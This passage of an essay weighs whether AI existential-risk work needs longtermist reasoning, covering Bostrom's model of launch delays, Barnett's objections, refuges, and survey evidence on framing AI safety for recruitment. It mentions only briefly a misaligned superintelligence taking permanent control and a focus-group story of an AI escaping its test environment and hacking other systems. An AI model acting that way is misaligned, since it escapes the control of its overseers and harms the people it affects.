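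Bostrom replied that it is normal in philosophy to work out what a serious moral position implies, and that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about all possible future people. Habryka answered that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. That seems right, and it suggests that few people hold the strict view Bostrom analysed, even if they care far less about the future than longtermists do.

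The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubted that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and complained that Bostrom never mentions consent. If he is right about the average person, a view based on what present people want could recommend much more caution than one based on their total years of life.

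Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. That is a large sacrifice by ordinary standards, but it leaves everyone with a very long expected life. So a moderate concern for the future, short of longtermism, is enough reason to want a much longer delay than Bostrom's strictest assumptions allow.

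Others complained that in Bostrom's model, superintelligence is almost the only route to a longer life. Bostrom considers the case where ordinary medicine defeats ageing first, and finds that a long wait could then make sense. But he never estimates how likely that case is, so it barely affects the main results.

### Research and delay

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, holds the position that MacAskill's first warning describes. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says he wants faster AI mainly because of what it could do for billions of people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, though at 170,000 deaths a day the figure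 is closer to 620 million.

Barnett's position is an imperfect test, because he also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly help. A longtermist who believed both might not want a delay either. But the trade-off he describes does depend on values, and Bostrom's assumptions can be used to quantify it.

Bostrom doesn't do this calculation himself. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 14 life-years to each person alive. With ordinary lifespans of 40 more years, it would be worth only 0.4. Someone who expects such long lives therefore has 35 times as much to gain from making the launch safer. (This doesn't move AI safety ahead of bed nets, because a child saved from malaria gets the same chance of a very long life.)

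Delay causes large losses for the same reason. When the risk is 20%, waiting a year deprives each person of about 27 life-years on average, so it has to lower the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. The delay Barnett considers acceptable easily meets this threshold, and the one he considers unacceptable falls far short. Safety research that doesn't delay the launch avoids this loss, so a person-affecting view can strongly support safety research while opposing long delays.

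A longtermist who expects a vast human future would usually take both of Barnett's trades. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on the cost of delayed technology showed that, if future people count, even very long delays can be best when they lower existential risk. But longtermists need not support every proposed pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into military programmes or to less careful developers, and these would worry a longtermist as much as anyone.

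The two views can disagree about one of the largest questions in AI policy, whether to delay AI development. Someone who joins the field out of fear for their own life might work with a longtermist on making AI systems safer but oppose that colleague's campaign for a 20-year moratorium.

### Disasters that some people survive

Zabel proposed telling people that they and their loved ones might die. A commenter called Arepo objected that this blurs existential risk and global catastrophic risk, because most things that could kill you and everyone you love would leave some of humanity alive. Arepo thought it misleading to recruit people with that fear and then tell them to work only on AI and pandemics that could kill everyone, while ignoring nuclear wars, climate disasters and pandemics that would kill 90% of people. Arepo wanted the movement either to do more about those disasters or to be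 open about which causes it prioritizes.

Vanessa Kosoy, who is not a longtermist but has made reducing existential risk from AI a life's mission, gave an example in the same discussion. Kosoy fears losing family, friends and acquaintances as well as humanity's future. By those values, a disaster that killed 99.99% of the population would be about as bad as extinction. A longtermist might think it far less bad, because the roughly 800,000 survivors could rebuild.

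Present-focused and longtermist views can differ on what people should work on. Suppose one project cuts the chance of a disaster that kills 90% of humanity by one percentage point, and another cuts the chance of extinction by half a point. With eight billion people alive, the first saves 72 million lives in expectation and the second saves 40 million. Someone who counts only present people should choose the first, while a longtermist who expects the survivors to recover should probably choose the second.

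For AI, the two views can also differ in the opposite direction. As Bostrom points out, a misaligned superintelligence might take control permanently without killing everyone. That would be an existential catastrophe even if most people lived out their lives, but someone motivated only by the fear of death would have less reason to prevent it. Kosoy, who is concerned about humanity's future, would still have a reason to prevent it, so the difference is greatest for people with the narrowest motives.

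### Work that may need longtermism

Refuges are the clearest case of a project that is hard to justify by present lives alone, because each would shelter only a small group of people to rebuild civilisation. Suppose a refuge could keep 1,000 people alive through a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. It would save ten present lives in expectation, which bed nets could do for about $55,000. A longtermist might pay many millions, because those 1,000 people could allow humanity to recover instead of going extinct. The case for refuges is weaker for AI than for pandemics, since a hostile superintelligence could presumably find them.

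Other projects aim to improve the far future, not just to ensure that people survive to see it. Alexander had acknowledged that longtermists might care more about raising economic growth by 0.01% a year, or about gradually improving society's values. The extra growth would make people only about 0.5% richer after 50 years, but about 10% richer after 1,000. He rarely saw longtermists working on such projects, because most of them expect AI either to end civilisation or to transform it within a century.

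*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists issues more relevant to AI, including value lock-in, the treatment of digital minds, and the rules for governing space. The argument for working on them now is that some chances to get them right may disappear before superintelligence exists to help. MacAskill takes value lock-in especially seriously, and thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost in scenarios where people solve alignment and then lock in bad values. A strict person-affecting view gives no weight to digital minds that nobody has created yet, which is the kind of conflict Zabel conceded. It also gives very little weight to who governs distant star systems.

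Longtermists disagree about what a good far future requires. Barnett argues that AI systems that replaced humanity could build a civilisation and spread through space, so the loss would be terrible for eight billion people but not astronomical. Charlie Guthmann replied in a comment that he also cares what those later lives would be like and would not want them to be full of torture. If Barnett is right about AI successors, caring about the far future gives less reason for caution than most longtermists suppose.

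Concern for the far future may still lead people to support ordinary measures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists concentration of power, and limits on what a government or company can do with advanced AI would protect people now as well as later. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it complained that Bostrom had left out the possibility that a few powerful people use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If people alive today could live for 1,400 years, they would endure that regime for centuries, so they would have good selfish reasons to prevent it. By contrast, a sealed refuge or a treaty on distant galaxies would do almost nothing for most people now alive.

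## Which frame persuades and recruits people

People who join for different reasons may later support different projects, so a recruiter can't judge a message only by how many people it attracts. Several commenters on Zabel's post doubted that fear of an imminent catastrophe would attract the colleagues they wanted. Others thought she had picked the wrong replacement for EA and longtermism.

### Objections to leading with the danger

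Ollie Base feared that settling on a pitch early would have delayed EA's focus on existential risk. He was somewhat less worried because EA's priorities hadn't changed much recently and because Zabel had convinced him that people who now worry mainly about imminent technology will probably continue to.

Jelle Donders shared MacAskill's worry that people recruited to a single cause might stay with it after better opportunities appear elsewhere. Donders also feared that a group built around one danger would talk less with people who favour other causes and would become dogmatic.

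But a mixed community can discourage comparison too. Zabel cites AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's point that people who share a movement with global health and animal charities find it awkward to argue that their own cause matters far more. Also, only some people need to compare causes, because a researcher who stays in AI safety too long wastes part of one career, while a funder who does so misdirects many. Zabel wanted to keep recruiting through EA as well, which would still supply people who compare causes. Donders's worry is therefore most serious for people who will go on to allocate funding.

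Nick Laing thought Zabel underrated the appeal of a developed philosophy. He wrote that lasting movements have one behind them, and gave the civil rights movement, religions, capitalism and socialism as examples. In his view, people who hear only that everyone might die will agree, but few will devote their lives to preventing it. One counterexample is the nuclear non-proliferation movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) attributes to people who remembered the Second World War. A field also needs employees, who don't have to be devoted to its cause. Vanessa Kosoy was willing to recruit talented people who didn't care about AI risk at all, if they found the mathematics interesting. Laing suggested that somebody test the question by starting a group against existential risk without drawing on EA's members.

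A commenter called JBentham found it potentially dishonest to work out how to get people to do things for reasons that the recruiter doesn't find the most compelling. Zabel had used honesty to argue the other way, against introducing people to EA when the recruiter expects them to end up in one part of it. In the first case the recruiter hides their own motive, and in the second they hide where they expect the recruit to end up. JBentham's remedy works for both. Recruiters would say what they believe and make it clear that they are also offering reasons to people with other values. Kosoy would have nothing more to disclose, since the danger to living people is already the main reason Kosoy gives for the work. Committed longtermists would have to admit that they would want much of the same work done even if that danger were small.

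David Nash would have dropped the umbrella terms for most purposes. He thought more people were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a general idea, especially senior professionals who already worked in AI or biology. He thought only a small group would need to think about existential risk as a whole. Jaime Sevilla preferred the umbrella term "global catastrophic risk" because it avoids contested assumptions about humanity's long-term future. Both were partly making claims about how listeners respond, which surveys can check.

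### Tests of the labels

MacAskill had already appealed to such surveys in his 2022 comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He thought these questions were easy to get wrong without data, and cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He reported that the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. Of the three best messages, one used COVID-19 to argue for preparing against threats to humanity's long-term future, one warned that your children or grandchildren could well face a catastrophe, and one asked for a good future for the generations after them. As labels, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both did better than "existential risk". AI came last among about ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for, although MacAskill didn't conclude much from that.

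A reader replied that the first two messages were much more about risk than about longtermism, and that the results therefore suggested that risk messages work better. That reading is reasonable, and none of the three messages includes an appeal to care about people thousands of years away. Nanda still thought longtermism was an unnecessary premise, and suspected that people had spent much more effort refining longtermist messages than AI ones.

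In November 2023, David Moss of Rethink Priorities wrote that he knew of no study that directly compared the labels, and that the work MacAskill had cited wasn't designed to. A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024) reported three pilot studies that compared them directly.

One study showed about 1,400 US adults either a moderate or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one mentioned the extinction of humanity. People generally preferred the moderate versions. The gap was large for factory farming and digital minds. There was no apparent gap for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned the destruction of humanity, so talk of human extinction doesn't always put people off.

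In another study, about 2,100 US adults said how much they liked nine ideas, including EA, longtermism and global catastrophic risk reduction. About a third saw only the names, a third only descriptions, and a third both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, and people picked it most often as their least favourite. Global catastrophic risk reduction was among the better-liked names, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". People also preferred "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

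The researchers described existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction in the same words, as a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. People who were shown both a name and a description saw this text under one of the two names, chosen at random. Comparing those two groups therefore tests only the effect of the name, not whether people care about the difference between a disaster that humanity survives and one that it doesn't.

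The remaining study gave about 1,200 UK adults names and descriptions together, and asked them to rate each idea from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). Moss gave some of the scores in the comments:

| Idea | Average rating | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
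| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were practically tied, so this study gives Nash no reason to expect that naming the cause beats every umbrella term. Respondents were also most interested in learning more about these two, and least interested in longtermism. Even so, they mildly liked longtermism on average, rating it above the neutral score of 4.

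The evidence supports MacAskill's distrust of armchair reasoning. Rethink Priorities asked users of Manifold, a prediction market, to guess six of the results, and they got four wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety.

However, the studies measured how much the general public likes an idea, while a recruiter needs to know what would make a few unusual people change careers. An idea most people like could easily recruit fewer of them than one that most people dislike and a few love. The description of longtermism also placed the future in question "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", which probably made it less appealing. A version about grandchildren might have done better. Nobody in these studies read Zabel's proposed message that they and their loved ones might die.

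Rethink Priorities called the findings preliminary and planned to test realistic advertisements by counting how many people wanted to join a mailing list. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports the organization's larger survey of about 5,600 US adults. That survey tracks attitudes to AI and other causes over time, so it doesn't show which frame works best.

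### Danger to the living as a public message

Trippenbach and Scala's team came closer to testing Zabel's message, and the result counted against it. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. The team wanted to find which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

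Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast AI could improve, and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. Their findings are compatible with the British results, since someone can approve of AI safety as a field and still be more likely to write to a politician after a message about layoffs. The method also only ranks the themes, so the one that comes last may still move some people.

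Trippenbach's team concede that early warnings of mortal danger moved people who already work on AI safety, and suggest that these people are unusual. The message that did worst with the public may therefore still help recruit researchers. Zabel wanted people who would take up the work, and there is no reason to think they would respond like a representative sample of Americans.

The two kinds of message can also be combined. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with conservative and liberal men and women began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then turned to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and finally to future catastrophes. This evidence comes from focus groups, and the story was meant to win support for safety rules.

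The best-known recent attempt to start with the catastrophe is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its title makes much the same appeal as Zabel's message. In March 2026 Soares presented the argument at Harvard for 13 minutes, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Soares also took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

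They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average increase was 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

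An hour spent on the danger can change what newcomers believe, without any introduction to longtermism. But the attendees had chosen to come to an event about that book, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares asked their questions immediately afterwards, so they couldn't find out whether the new beliefs lasted or whether anyone acted on them. They also had no second audience that heard a longtermist talk instead.

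### How people have entered the field

Zabel's strongest counterargument was that few people she knew had entered the field through the existential risk frame alone. Her old team has since published figures in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), where Asya Bergal describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers, without any suggested answers. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%). Eleven percent named Yudkowsky's writing, and 5% named MacAskill's.

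Most of these influences belong to the EA or rationalist communities, which supports Zabel's impression. The sample probably exaggerates these communities' role, because the team found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and respondents knew that a funder of those organisations was running the survey. The answers also mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before the direct route had much chance to develop. An EA influence also doesn't show which frame persuaded someone, because a student could join an EA group and hear mainly about AI.

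Bergal also collected individual stories, which she says she picked herself. Although Nanda thinks recruiters can skip the philosophy, he found EA through online reading as a teenager, joined the EA group at Cambridge, and had a call with 80,000 Hours that made him less of a perfectionist about trying AI safety. He nearly took a job in finance. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, is closer to the kind of recruit Zabel had in mind. He had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard, and made most of his close friends there. He says that being around people who planned careers in the field was probably necessary for him to consider one. That partly supports Laing, because fear alone didn't get Kaufman into the work, but he credits the people around him rather than a philosophy.

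According to Bergal, many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and it is now more common to encounter it directly. She gives no numbers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that videos, podcasts and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, are often people's first introduction to AI safety. The direct route has become large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, and says that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

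These numbers don't show why the fellows applied. They suggest that AI safety research isn't short of applicants, so a more popular message would help mainly by attracting people with different abilities than current applicants have.

Some longtermists think their frame attracts better people. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* believed that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the leading technical contributors to AI safety. The commenter also thought that longtermists made up most of the people who think clearly about how strange the future could become, and that this habit makes their research more useful. The post's author granted that longtermism had motivated many people, but estimated a 10–40% chance that talking about it had also driven away a number of less philosophical people who would have done good work. Neither had data on the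 people who stayed away, and a survey of people already in the field can't provide it.

### The change of labels

Open Philanthropy renamed Zabel's team well before Rethink Priorities published its pilots. It also renamed the larger division that included her team, describing it as "formerly known as the Longtermism team". Zabel later explained that people doing outreach had often wanted to talk about AI or catastrophic risks all along, and were using less accurate terms out of habit. Her post and the renaming probably had similar reasons behind them, but she didn't say that one led to the other.

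Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, renamed its "creating a better future" cause area "reducing global catastrophic risks". Michael Townsend, a researcher there, said that arguments in several posts, including Zabel's, were a large part of the motivation. By March 2025, 80,000 Hours had announced that it would shift its strategy to focus more on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This shift goes further than renaming a cause area and is closer to Nash's advice.

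Barnes was mildly against the change of label. He expected the new label to bring in more money and people, which he thought good by longtermist standards. But "global catastrophic risk" makes it harder to distinguish extinction from disasters that humanity survives. It also leaves out longtermist projects that have little to do with catastrophes, such as reforming institutions or investing money to give away much later.

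Barnes was more worried about how people would reason. Suppose that reducing these risks is the best use of money only if longtermism is true, and that longtermism is false. Impartial donors should then switch to helping people or animals alive today, but those who came straight into AI safety might never compare it with other causes. Donders raised the same objection, and it matters more because the near-term case depends so much on guesses about what safety work achieves. Barnes also thought it somewhat deceptive to change the label for public relations while keeping the same motive. He found it disorienting that a community which had promoted longtermism so loudly in 2022 was now dropping the word with so little explanation.

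Kosoy answered that the new label accurately described AI safety researchers who aren't longtermists. Townsend said that Giving What We Can wanted a term that donors with different motives could share, and that it would still recommend projects that make sense only to longtermists. This answers the charge of deception, as long as the organisation tells donors which projects those are. Stephen Clare suggested talking about "caring for future generations", which keeps the longtermist motive and sounds warmer. The American study of names and descriptions did not include this phrase among its nine ideas.

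Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 to reflect its work with a growing number of donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Eli Rose now directs the capacity building team that Zabel used to run. The organization's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* still lists projects that strengthen the EA movement among those it funds, which fits Zabel's wish to keep that route open.

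Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, is aimed at people who want to work on catastrophic risks from AI or biotechnology. Its list of desired qualities mentions neither EA nor longtermism, though applicants should be comfortable "thinking in terms of expected value".
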